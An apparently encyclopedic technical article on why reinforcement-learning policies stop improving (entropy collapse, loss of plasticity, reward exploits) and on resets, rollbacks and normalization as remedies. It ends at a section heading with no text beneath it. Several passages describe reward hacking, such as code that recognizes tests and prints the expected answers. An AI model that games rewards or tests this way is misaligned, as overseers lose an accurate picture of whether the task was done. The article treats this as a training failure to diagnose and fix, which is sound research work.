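# Resets and checkpoint rollback as remedies for locked-in reinforcement-learning policies

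## How a policy becomes locked in, and what can be reset

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring what it did, and making it more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. The system being trained is called the *policy*. It is a rule, now usually a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability. The actions are button presses in a video game, or tokens in a language model, which are the fragments of words it writes one after another. The score, called the *reward*, can come from the game itself, from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code, or from a second network that predicts human ratings.

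A *locked-in policy* is one whose behavior barely changes under further training, even when a better behavior would earn more reward. It may be stuck at a mediocre level of performance, or it may have settled into a *reward exploit* (or reward hack), a behavior that earns reward without doing the intended task, such as code that recognizes the tests and prints the expected answers. Engineers have tried undoing some of the training by giving part of the network fresh random weights, clearing the optimizer's memory, or doing a *rollback*, which means discarding recent training and resuming from a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved earlier in the run. Which of these might work depends on why the policy stopped changing.

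### How the training works

Most of the language-model training at issue uses *policy-gradient* methods. The policy makes some attempts at a task and the reward function scores them. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, roughly the score one would have expected anyway, and what remains is each attempt's *advantage*. The weights then move so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and attempts with a negative one less so. In symbols, the update follows

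$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[A(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

where θ stands for the weights, π for the policy, τ for an attempt and A for its advantage. The average runs over attempts drawn from the policy itself, and much of the trouble with lock-in comes from that subscript.

Some algorithms for games and robots make training data less dependent on the current policy by using a *replay buffer*, a store of past interactions from which the network keeps learning. The buffer can retain examples of a behavior for a while after the policy stops producing it. Language-model training mostly uses fresh samples instead, which can give better results. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared two versions of the same fine-tuning method on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, one learning from the starting model's answers and the other from the current model's.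 They performed similarly early on, but fresh sampling did clearly better later. However, with fresh sampling, a behavior the current policy never produces disappears from the training data.

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the algorithm behind many of the runs described below. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of about the policy's size to supply the baseline. GRPO does without it. For each question the policy writes a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, and answer i gets the advantage

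$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

which then applies to every token in that answer. Both methods also clip the update, so that one batch has little incentive to move a sampled token's probability very far. To train its reasoning model R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, drew 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, for 10,400 steps.

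If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. The denominator is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. A group of sixteen answers that all use the same exploit and earn the same reward therefore neither reinforces nor discourages that exploit.

The GRPO objective also includes a penalty for departing from a *reference policy*, a frozen model that is usually the one that entered reinforcement learning. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an output and the reference's. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. DeepSeek-AI set it to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. A policy can move far from where it started over thousands of steps,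 and the company wanted to balance exploration against stability.

### Three causes and their tests

The network may have lost the ability to learn. *Loss of plasticity* is a decline, over long training, in how well a network can learn from new data within a fixed training budget. It differs from forgetting, because a network can retain everything it learned and still learn new things slowly. Supervised training on a new task tests for it, because the engineer supplies the right answers and the policy does not have to find them. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) ran such a test at intervals during multilingual training. Each time, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, a language absent from the main run, recorded how fast its error fell, and discarded the copy. They also reset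 the optimizer's state at the start of each task so that stale state would not be mistaken for a fault in the weights. For a locked-in policy, the matching test is to fine-tune copies of the policy and an earlier checkpoint on demonstrations of the same new task. If both learn at the same speed, loss of plasticity is not the problem.

A policy can also become locked in when the network is able to learn the better behavior but never samples it. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability, and *entropy collapse* is the concentration of that probability on so few outputs that alternatives stop appearing. The test is to draw many samples from the same starting point and count the different outcomes. *ENVS* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, drew 8 samples at each of 54 states, computed the entropy H of the actions in bits, and converted it into an effective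 number of actions, 2^H. Two actions sampled equally often have an entropy of 1 bit, so their effective number is 2.

Pass@k, a common measure for written answers, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained three models with GRPO and tested each on four mathematics benchmarks. On the Minerva benchmark, training raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math's score from 11.6% to 29.4% with one attempt but lowered it from 66.9% to 60.7% with 256 attempts. The many-attempt score fell in ten of the twelve model-benchmark pairings. In those cases, the models became more reliable at what they could already do but lost some answers they had occasionally reached before.

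The remaining possibility is that nothing is broken. If the exploit earns more reward than honest answers, a policy that sticks to it is doing what its training specified, and "locked in" is a misnomer. Researchers can test for this by sorting outputs by behavior and comparing the average reward for each behavior on the same prompts. If the policy no longer produces honest answers, they can write some or take them from an earlier checkpoint, then score them with the reward function. DeepSeek-AI had this problem with a reward model for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell, so the company restricted preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's guide to such training, describes a run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy dropped. When reward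 rises and evaluation scores fall, Verma first checks the components of the reward and the behavior they produce. When entropy collapses, Verma first checks the entropy itself, the spread of rewards and the length of answers.

It makes sense to run the reward test first, since it takes little effort and a bad result makes the other tests unnecessary. One cause can also lead to another. A faulty reward can lead the policy to learn an exploit and concentrate its probability there. If engineers then repair the reward, the policy doesn't change because it no longer samples anything else.

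### A rare behavior in numbers

A small example shows how strong that trap is. Take a policy with two behaviors, a legitimate one with probability p and an exploit with probability 1 − p. A softmax, the usual function for the purpose, turns the network's raw scores (its *logits*) into these probabilities. If the two behaviors earn r_L and r_E, the expected reward is p·r_L + (1 − p)·r_E, and its slope with respect to the legitimate behavior's logit is

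$$p(1-p)\,(r_L - r_E)$$

If the exploit earns more reward, the difference in brackets is negative and training pushes the policy the wrong way at any value of p. If the policy has collapsed, p(1 − p) is close to zero, and so is the slope. The formula doesn't capture loss of plasticity, where the network can no longer turn a slope on a logit into a changed logit without damaging something else.

Suppose engineers repair the reward so that the legitimate behavior earns 1 and the exploit earns 0. At p = 0.5 the slope is 0.25. At p = 0.001 it is 0.000999, about 250 times smaller. That slope is an average, and in practice the signal is infrequent. With 16 samples per prompt and p = 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups (1 − 0.999¹⁶) contain a legitimate answer. The other 98.4% give no signal because all their samples earn the same reward. With 32 such groups per batch, about two steps in five include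 at least one legitimate answer.

When a group contains only one legitimate answer, GRPO reinforces it strongly. Its advantage is √15, about 3.9, against −0.26 for each of the other fifteen answers, whatever the size of the reward gap, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the gap. So at a probability of 0.001, learning starts slowly, but the policy probably isn't permanently trapped. But at a probability of one in a million, only one group in 62,500 contains a legitimate answer. With 32 groups per step, that happens in one step in about 2,000, or about five times in a run as long as R1-Zero's.

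Nguyen and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a softmax policy with many actions, and identify another difficulty. When training lowers the probability of a wrong answer, most of that probability shifts to answers that were already likely, whether right or wrong. Their Qwen models initially solved problems in either code or ordinary prose. Prose was more accurate on the training problems at first, and training nearly eliminated code, even though code had initially been more accurate on the Minerva test.

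The KL penalty does not reliably prevent this. In the two-behavior example, it pulls the policy back toward the reference with a strength of β·p(1 − p) times the gap in log-odds between them, so the pull fades along with everything else as p shrinks. The penalty is also weak to begin with. If an exploit earns 1 more reward than honest work, the penalty balances that advantage only at a log-odds gap of 1/β. With β at 0.04, that gap is 25, enough to multiply the odds in favor of the exploit by about seventy billion. This figure is only illustrative, because real GRPO rescales rewards and averages the penalty over tokens, but Nguyen and colleagues also found that neither the penalty nor clipping stopped the narrowing. Clipping acts on the answers in the current batch, and the share of probability changes beyond the clipping range kept growing on a fixed set of other answers.

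### Entropy collapse in recent work

Entropy collapse is the best documented of the three causes in language models. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) reports that under PPO and GRPO, entropy usually drops early and keeps falling toward zero. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) adds that the more severe the collapse, the less closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

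Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derived the mechanism. To a first approximation, and if the gradients of different actions do not overlap, the change in entropy at a given state is proportional to

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[A(a)\,L(a)\,\pi(a)\right]$$

where L is the action's log-probability minus the average log-probability. Rewarding an action that is already likely sharpens the distribution, and rewarding an unlikely one flattens it. A pretrained model tends to favor good answers from the start, so the sharpening wins. *ENVS* cites measurements by Cui and colleagues, who found the relevant covariance positive throughout training under four different algorithms. The effect compounds, too, since each update draws its samples from the policy that the last one narrowed.

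In Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, GRPO removed nearly 90% of the policy's entropy. The team then took models trained on competition mathematics and trained them on AppWorld, a benchmark of tool-use tasks, and also did the reverse. Over three random seeds, the GRPO models did markedly worse on the second task than models whose entropy the team had preserved. Becker, Philips and Garg (2026), in *Continued Training with Entropy Preserving RL*, found much the same with a 35-billion-parameter model at the company Applied Compute. Under GRPO, entropy per token fell from about 0.24 to 0.05 on the first task, and on the second task the model improved for a while and then got worse. A variant that held entropy near 0.26 matched GRPO on the first task and kept improving on the second, so scores on the first task did not predict the difference on the second.

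Both teams attribute the failure to lost exploration, and they may well be right. The early improvement in Becker and colleagues' run suggests that their network could still learn. But loss of plasticity can also make a model learn a second task badly, and neither team reports the supervised test that would distinguish the two causes.

Petrenko and colleagues traced part of the entropy collapse to rounding error, which a reset would not fix. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to a 16-bit format called bfloat16. This inflates the probability ratios that clipping depends on, which holds back increases for unlikely tokens. With the rounding fixed and a more precise 16-bit format in use, entropy rose instead of collapsing on the same task under DAPO, a GRPO variant with looser clipping on increases. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that mathematical performance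 suffers when entropy explodes as well as when it collapses, because a policy that is too random seldom produces a useful answer to learn from.

### What can be reset

Engineers can reset four things, alone or together.

| Reset | What it could in principle address | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, wholly or partly, toward random or earlier values | Loss of plasticity; also entropy collapse, if the new values spread probability more widely | Whatever the untouched weights hold, plus any replay buffer |
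| Optimizer state, the running averages of past gradients that an optimizer such as Adam keeps for each weight | Slow or unstable learning due to stale averages, which can pass for loss of plasticity | All the weights, so behavior is unchanged at first |
| Reference policy | A penalty that holds the policy back; with an older reference, possibly entropy collapse | All the weights |
| Whole checkpoint (rollback) | Loss of plasticity or entropy collapse that set in after the save | Only what the model had learned by then |

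Full re-initialization suits small control networks, which can relearn from a replay buffer. The experiments on early overfitting in simulated robot control relied on this. In a language model, it would erase the pretraining. Replacing the reference with the current policy, as DeepSeek-AI did, brings the penalty to zero and lets the policy move further from the old reference. But if the policy has already adopted an exploit, the penalty then discourages it from abandoning that exploit. Restoring an older reference pulls the policy back toward earlier behavior, with the weakness at small p described above. A related remedy, *self-distillation*, trains a checkpoint from before the reinforcement learning on outputs of the later policy. This can transfer skills to fresher weights, but it also transfers exploits unless someone filters them out.

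The table has no entry for a reward that still reinforces the exploit, because none of these resets changes the reward. Rolling back to a checkpoint from before the exploit removes the behavior for the moment but leaves the incentive in place. Later experiments give evidence on how often the exploit then returns.

In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a rollback aimed at one diagnosed cause. They were training a 9-billion-parameter web research agent that used tools for up to 75 rounds, and they wanted to distinguish harmful collapse from the ordinary fall in entropy as a policy gains justified confidence. They declared a collapse only when, over several consecutive checks, average entropy dropped sharply while the average score for correct answers stayed flat. They then restored the weights and optimizer state from step 20, increased the entropy bonus, cut the learning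 rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, and resumed training. Entropy eventually recovered, and validation scores rose above those of the original run.

The original run had passed through the same step-20 checkpoint, so the rollback alone cannot explain the difference. The rollback restored a policy that still had some variety, and the two settings changed together presumably produced the rest of the improvement. The size of the gain is also uncertain. The resumed run's final validation score was 42.3% with 75 rounds of tool use allowed, but the published figure for 50 rounds is 35.7%. The intervention ended a performance plateau; the team reported no reward exploit at that point in the run.

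## Periodic resets in Atari and simulated robot control

Resets became a common tool in reinforcement learning through work on small networks that play Atari games or move simulated robots. Engineers can erase such a network's weights and let it relearn from its replay buffer. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues found that doing this at regular intervals raised scores, sometimes by a lot. They attributed the lower scores without resets to *primacy bias*, overfitting to early experience that damages later learning.

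The algorithms they tested differ from the policy-gradient methods described above. Each trains a network, often called the *critic*, to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s. For every stored step of experience, the estimate moves toward the target

$$y = r + \gamma\,Q(s', a')$$

where r is the reward at that step, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The target contains the network's own estimate, so an error can feed on itself. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for robot control, also trains a policy network to pick actions that the critic rates highly, with a bonus for entropy.

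### Two experiments on early overfitting

The first experiment tested an extreme case of early overfitting. SAC normally updates its networks once per environment step. On quadruped-run, where a simulated four-legged robot has to run, Nikishin and colleagues let SAC collect 100 data points, made 100,000 updates on them, and then returned to the normal schedule. The agent still had not recovered after almost a million new steps.

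Nobody would train an agent this way in practice, so the second experiment is more informative. The team ran SAC on the same task with nine updates per step, which an engineer might well choose to get more out of scarce data. The agent performed poorly. The team then gave its replay buffer to a new network with random weights. The new network's score rose quickly and approached the best possible, which showed that the failing agent had collected good enough data but could not learn from it.

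Something similar happened in a task where a cart must swing a pole upright and the agent gets no reward until it succeeds. One stuck agent scored close to zero, although about 2% of the attempts in its buffer had reached the goal. With resets, the same algorithm learned a nearly optimal policy. Entropy collapse can't explain the stuck agent's failure, because the agent did sample the better behavior.

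### The recipe and the scores

The team applied resets to three algorithms, SAC, SPR and DrQ. SPR plays Atari from the screen and also learns to predict its own future internal representations. SAC and DrQ control simulated robots, but SAC receives the state of the robot's body directly, while DrQ uses camera images.

| Algorithm and tasks | Weights reset | Interval | Score without resets | Score with resets |
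|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 layers | 20,000 steps | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, 10 control tasks | All layers of all networks | 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, 19 control tasks | Last 3 of 7 layers in the policy and critic | 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |

The scores are *interquartile means*, the average of the middle half of all runs, which keeps a few very easy or very hard tasks from dominating. On the Atari scale, 0 is random play and 1 is an average human. The maximum score on the control tasks is 1,000. The 95% confidence intervals with and without resets are well separated for SPR and DrQ but overlap for SAC.

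Each reset also cleared the optimizer's statistics for the affected weights, but this mattered very little. Resetting only DrQ's optimizer left training unchanged, while resetting only the weights gave nearly the full benefit. The team attributes this to how quickly Adam's running averages fade. With the usual settings, the average of past gradients fades in about 10 updates and the average of squared gradients in about 1,000, which is a short time in runs this long. In a language-model run of a few thousand updates, 1,000 is a much larger share, so the finding may not carry over.

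DrQ did about equally well when each reset restored the layers' exact starting values instead of drawing new random ones, so the original random weights were not the problem. The number of layers reset mattered more. Resetting all of SPR's layers noticeably hurt its performance, and Nikishin and colleagues suspect that much of what an Atari agent learns is stored in the earlier layers, which process the image.

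They also tried ordinary ways of limiting overfitting. SAC scored 501 on its own, 412 with a penalty on large weights, and 219 with dropout, which switches off random units during training. In the experiment with 100,000 early updates, the agent did not recover at any of the eleven strengths of weight penalty they tried.

### Why the agents recover

A reset makes the agent worse at first, because it replaces trained weights with random ones. On cheetah-run, which SAC learns without help, the score dropped after each reset and returned to its old level within a few thousand steps, with no further gain. On hopper-hop and humanoid-run, where SAC tends to get stuck, the score recovered and then rose above its old level.

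The quick recovery depends on the replay buffer, which the resets normally leave intact. When the team also emptied DrQ's buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch every time, and performance suffered badly. They suggest thinking of the buffer as a crude model of the world. It records what happened after each action, so a new network can learn a good policy from it without repeating the experience.

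This fast relearning is a problem for reward exploits. If a buffer held many high-scoring examples of an exploit, a fresh network would presumably learn it as fast as these agents relearned to run. Engineers would have to delete those examples or rescore them under a corrected reward. Language models that train only on fresh samples have no buffer from which to relearn after a reset. The studies of this kind measured task score, and none of their tests contained a reward exploit.

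### More updates, more resets

Resets do most of their work when an agent trains many times on the same data. The usual measure is the *replay ratio*, the number of updates per step in the environment. Nikishin and colleagues ran SAC at ratios from 1 to 256, with these interquartile means:

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
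| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Resets lowered SAC's average score at one update per step, though the confidence intervals overlap, and more than doubled it at 32 updates per step. The reported gain from 501 to 656 compares each version at its best settings, so the training schedules differ. SAC without resets scored 501 with one update per step. SAC with resets scored 656 with nine updates per step and targets that counted three real rewards before relying on the critic's estimate. With those same settings and no resets, it scored 413. The agent with resets learned more from each step of experience but used about nine times as many updates.

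Extra updates start to harm performance at different points in different set-ups. *AltNet* (2025) reports that SAC without resets improved when the replay ratio rose from 1 to 8 but did substantially worse at 32.

Building on these results, D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier* that each update uses up some of a network's ability to learn, so at a high replay ratio the ability runs out before the agent has collected enough data. They therefore scheduled resets by the number of updates instead of the number of steps. The open-source library nnabla-rl, for example, resets its version of their SAC agent every 2.56 million updates by default, which is every 80,000 steps at 32 updates per step and every 20,000 at 128. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) lists 128 as the highest ratio reported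 for the method.

Even with the buffer, the agent still needed new experience. In a thread about the work, D'Oro (2023) wrote that the agent could do part of its updating offline, without acting, but not too much. Even a tiny amount of data collected by the current policy made a difference. D'Oro also described the replay ratio as a way to trade computation against data, depending on which is easier to obtain.

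### Partial resets in BBF

The team's Atari agent, SR-SPR, used a softer reset for the convolutional layers, which process the image. The technique, called *shrink and perturb*, replaces the weights θ with a mixture

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\,\phi$$

where φ is a fresh random draw. SR-SPR set α to 0.2, so these layers kept most of what they had learned, and it fully re-initialized the later layers.

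In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) made the agent's network much larger and found that a stronger reset, with α at 0.5, worked better. They suspect that larger networks overfit faster and need more correction. Their agent, BBF, resets every 40,000 updates. At eight updates per step, that is every 5,000 steps, or about twenty times in a run of 100,000 steps (roughly two hours of human play). After a run of that length, BBF's interquartile mean score was above the human level and about twice SR-SPR's.

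BBF also changes its learning targets after each reset. Each target initially uses ten real rewards before relying on the critic's estimate, and this number falls to three over the next 10,000 updates. Targets with more real rewards teach a new network faster but end up less accurate, so reducing the number gradually speeds up recovery without leaving the agent with a worse final policy.

Removing the resets clearly hurt BBF. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists resets as BBF's third most important component, after the larger network and the higher replay ratio. But the benefit of resets may not last in longer runs. When Schwarzer and colleagues trained their agents for a million steps at two updates per step, SR-SPR's lead over plain SPR faded by the end. BBF stayed ahead of both, but it differs from them in many other ways. Resets may mainly have helped SR-SPR learn faster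 while data was scarce.

### The price of each reset

The drop in performance after a reset is harmless in a simulator but could be dangerous on a physical robot or in a car, because the agent acts on nearly random weights until it relearns. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents*, using Safety Gym, a set of tasks that assign a cost when a simulated robot enters a hazardous state. Adding ordinary resets to a version of SAC designed for safety raised its return slightly, but the cost during training rose sharply because each reset erased what the agent had learned about which states to avoid.

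Their alternative is to train several agents on one shared buffer and reset them in turn. At every step each agent proposes an action, and the system picks one at random, favoring those with higher estimated value. The critic that has gone longest without a reset estimates these values, so the system seldom picks poor actions proposed by the most recently reset agent. With just two agents, the performance drops on humanoid-run almost disappeared. In Safety Gym the method earned more reward than ordinary resets, with far fewer safety violations.

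The ensemble also solved a four-room maze in which both the basic algorithm and ordinary resets failed. Reaching the goal takes a lot of exploration, and Kim and colleagues think that a single agent kept losing its skill before it could use it. Resets can thus make exploration harder, which counts against using them as a general cure for a policy that has stopped trying alternatives.

A narrower method re-initializes only the units that have become nearly inactive. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that this also avoids the collapse at higher replay ratios.

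### Is it really overfitting?

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the first experiment on a simpler task, in which a robotic finger spins an object, and came to a different diagnosis. They trained SAC on 1,000 random samples for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates, then let training continue normally. With more early updates, the agent started learning later. It could still learn, but it needed a long time and many samples.

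With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, no true value can exceed 100, but the critic's estimates grew far too large even for states and actions in the training data. Overfitting doesn't explain this, because an overfitted network should be accurate on the data it has memorized. Hussing and colleagues think that the critic first overrates actions missing from the data, that these estimates enter the targets, and that the momentum in Adam then drives the values up further. When they forced the policy to stay close to the recorded actions, the estimates grew much less. They also found this runaway growth in ordinary training at 32 updates per step, at arbitrary times and not just early on, so "primacy" may be the wrong word for part of the problem.

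Their remedy takes one line of code. It divides the critic's last hidden features x by their length,

$$f(x) = \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert_2}$$

so that only the final layer sets the scale of the values. With this change, the agent began learning immediately after 100,000 early updates. On 15 control tasks, the normalized agent at eight updates per step had about the same average score as SAC with resets at 32. In the "dog" tasks, which involve a complicated simulated body, SAC with resets did no better than a random policy, but the normalized agent learned well at one update per step. A reset can't help much if the agent never earns any reward between resets.

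Even with normalization, the agent's performance dropped slightly at 32 updates per step. Combining normalization with full resets gave the best results by average and interquartile mean. Resetting only the policy network recovered much of the lost performance, so part of the problem was outside the critic.

Exploding value estimates could explain Nikishin and colleagues' second experiment just as well as overfitting, because a fresh critic can learn from good data that a critic with wildly wrong values can't use. This explanation weakens the case for applying the results to language models. GRPO trains no critic, so exploding value estimates can't lock in a policy there, and a reset can't help by replacing a broken critic.

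### Normalization in place of resets

Newer control agents are designed to prevent the damage. In *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization*, Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025) object that resets cause regular drops in performance, waste computation, and work for poorly understood reasons. They traced training problems in their own agent to growing weights. If a network normalizes its signals at each layer, multiplying the weights by a constant c leaves its output unchanged but divides the gradient by c, so updates have less effect as the weights grow. The weights also grew faster at higher replay ratios.

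Resets may work partly because they return overgrown weights to their original size. Palenicek and colleagues instead rescaled the weights in the critic's first two layers to a fixed length after every update. Across 25 control tasks with ten runs each, their agent at five updates per step was competitive with BRO, a strong agent that makes ten updates per step and periodically resets all its weights. They did not test more than five updates per step, so the result doesn't cover the very high ratios at which resets had helped most.

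Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, went further and fixed the length of both weights and features throughout the network. They also rescaled rewards and trained the critic to predict a distribution of returns. Their agent, SimbaV2, averaged a normalized score of 0.848 on 57 control tasks with one update per step, compared with 0.807 for BRO. It kept improving with more computation and needed no resets. These comparisons are between whole agents that differ in more than whether they reset.

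*FlashSAC* (2026) describes a robot-control agent that uses a low replay ratio. The agent gathers data from many simulators at once, stores up to 10 million steps, and trains larger networks with far fewer updates. It also constrains the critic to keep training stable. Where simulated data is plentiful, an engineer can avoid the heavy data reuse that made resets attractive.

Resets remain in use where data is scarce. *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (2025) used full SAC resets in agents that choose which experiment to run next. In November 2026, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox published an Atari agent that keeps BBF's resets and averages the value estimates of five BBF networks (*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*). At two updates per step, it had an interquartile mean of 0.96, against 0.84 for a single BBF.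 A single network widened to about the same total size, with BBF's other settings unchanged, reached 0.72, so the standard reset schedule did not prevent a much larger network from performing worse. Feigenbaum and colleagues did not test their agent without resets, so it is unclear how much it still needs them.

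## Loss of plasticity in long-running control agents

The Atari and robot agents that benefited from periodic resets could relearn from a replay buffer. PPO has no such buffer. It collects a batch of experience with the current policy, makes several passes over it and discards it, which makes PPO the closest of the standard control algorithms to language-model training. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2024) shows that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn when training goes on long enough. It points out that re-initializing a whole PPO agent would make it forget everything it had learned, and proposes re-initializing a few units at a time instead.

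### Thousands of small classification tasks

The team began with image classification, where poor exploration can't explain a decline in learning. Each task was to tell apart two of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet picture collection, such as cats and houses, which gives about half a million possible tasks. The network trained on 1,200 images from one pair of classes, was tested on 200 others from that pair, and then moved on to the next pair. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a fall in accuracy meant that the network had become worse at learning.

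On the early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear model, which has no hidden layers. Changing the learning rate altered when the decline began but didn't prevent it.

In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network on five classes of the CIFAR-100 image set, then added five more at a time while continuing to train on the old ones. Up to 40 classes, the network was more accurate than one trained from scratch on the same data. At 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower. They therefore expect little loss of plasticity in ordinary fine-tuning, where a model learns only a few new tasks.

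### An ant on changing ground

The team used PPO to control a simulated ant with eight joints. The ant earned a reward for moving forward and a bonus of 1 for every time step, minus penalties for large actions and hard contacts. Every 2 million steps, the ground's friction changed to a value within a hundredfold range, and the ant had to adapt its gait.

When Dohare and colleagues used PPO to control a simulated ant and repeatedly changed the friction, PPO performed well until the first change and then got steadily worse. It also failed when friction stayed constant. Average performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Researchers typically stop such runs at about 3 million steps, which may be why the problem went unnoticed for so long. A policy changes its own training data as it improves, so the network has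 to keep adapting even when the task is fixed. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to both forgetting and loss of plasticity, because the agent lost a good policy and then could not relearn one.

Part of the failure comes from the optimizer. Adam divides its average of past gradients by the square root of its average of squared gradients, and at the usual decay rates (0.9 and 0.999) the second average responds much more slowly than the first. If gradients have been tiny and then become steadily larger in a single jump, Adam's steps grow to more than six times their normal size within a dozen updates, before the denominator catches up. *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found that such a jump can leave most of a network's units permanently inactive. Setting both decay rates to 0.99 removes the overshoot. On the ant task, this change delayed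 the collapse but did not prevent it.

### Continual backpropagation, step by step

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, adds a small selective reset to every ordinary training update:

1. It scores each hidden unit by how much the unit contributes to the next layer. The score, or utility, is a running average of the size of the unit's output times the total size of its outgoing weights:

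$$u \leftarrow \eta\,u + (1-\eta)\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|$$

   Here h is the unit's output, the w's are its outgoing weights, and η is 0.99.

2. It exempts every unit that has gone through fewer than m updates since its last initialization. This is the *maturity threshold*.
3. It multiplies the number of remaining units in the layer by a small *replacement rate* ρ and adds the result to a running total. When the total exceeds one, it replaces the unit with the lowest utility.
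4. It gives the replacement random incoming weights, as at the start of training, and outgoing weights of zero.

A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it has no effect on the network's output until training changes them. The zero weights also give the unit a utility of zero, so without the exemption for new units, the algorithm would immediately replace it again.

In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit of a 512-unit layer every 200 updates. The ant experiment used a higher replacement rate, ρ = 0.0001, with a maturity threshold m of 10,000 updates. At these values, the number of units replaced over 10,000 updates equals the number eligible for replacement, so in the long run about half of each layer is less than 10,000 updates old.

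Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, a network trained with it reached its best accuracy in about 10 passes over the data, against about 125 for a newly initialized network, so it had kept something useful from earlier tasks. With continual backpropagation and a light L2 penalty, which pulls all weights toward zero, the ant largely kept adapting as friction changed, and it improved throughout the run when friction was constant.

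An L2 penalty alone also prevented the ant's collapse, but only at ten times that strength. The weights then stayed so small that the agent could not commit to good behavior, and it remained locked into a suboptimal policy even though the network did not deteriorate.

### How PPO's safeguard fails

In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) studied PPO agents playing six Atari games and controlling four simulated bodies. They focused on the agents' *features*, the outputs of the last hidden layer, from which the policy picks an action. They measured the features' *rank*, the number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of their variation.

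The signals entering that layer grew in every task. Rank eventually fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight control set-ups, which tested four bodies with two kinds of unit each. Performance collapsed in three games and on three of the bodies. More passes over each batch made the collapse happen earlier, much as higher replay ratios do in agents with a buffer. To test plasticity directly, the team also trained copies of saved checkpoints to imitate a random network. The error rose sharply in copies of checkpoints from around the time of the collapse.

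In the failed policies, every unit in the last hidden layer had stopped activating, so only constant terms determined the action probabilities. The policies chose almost at random, with the same probabilities in every state. Their entropy was high, so this was not entropy collapse, and an engineer who watched only for falling entropy would miss it.

PPO's clipping is meant to prevent drastic policy changes, but it only stops a sample from moving the policy too far in that sample's own state. Updates computed on other states can still move it. Suppose only one unit in the last layer still works, so the network represents state x by a single number φ(x) and state y by αφ(x). With two possible actions, an update on x that shifts the log-odds there by δ also shifts them at y by αδ. If α is 2, the log-odds at y move twice as far, and updates on x keep moving them after y has reached its own clipping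 limit. In a healthy network, updates on different states interfere much less. In the Atari runs, probability ratios went far beyond the clipping limits around the collapse.

To test whether the features were responsible, Moalla and colleagues added a penalty on how far the layer's incoming signals moved during each round of updates. On two games that had shown collapses, the penalty raised the rank, reduced violations of the clipping limit and prevented the collapse. Clearing Adam's averages after every batch sometimes improved performance but did not prevent collapse. The networks were small and lacked normalization layers, so the result may not apply directly to language models. However, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues have measured loss of plasticity in language models too.

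### Remedies that work without a buffer

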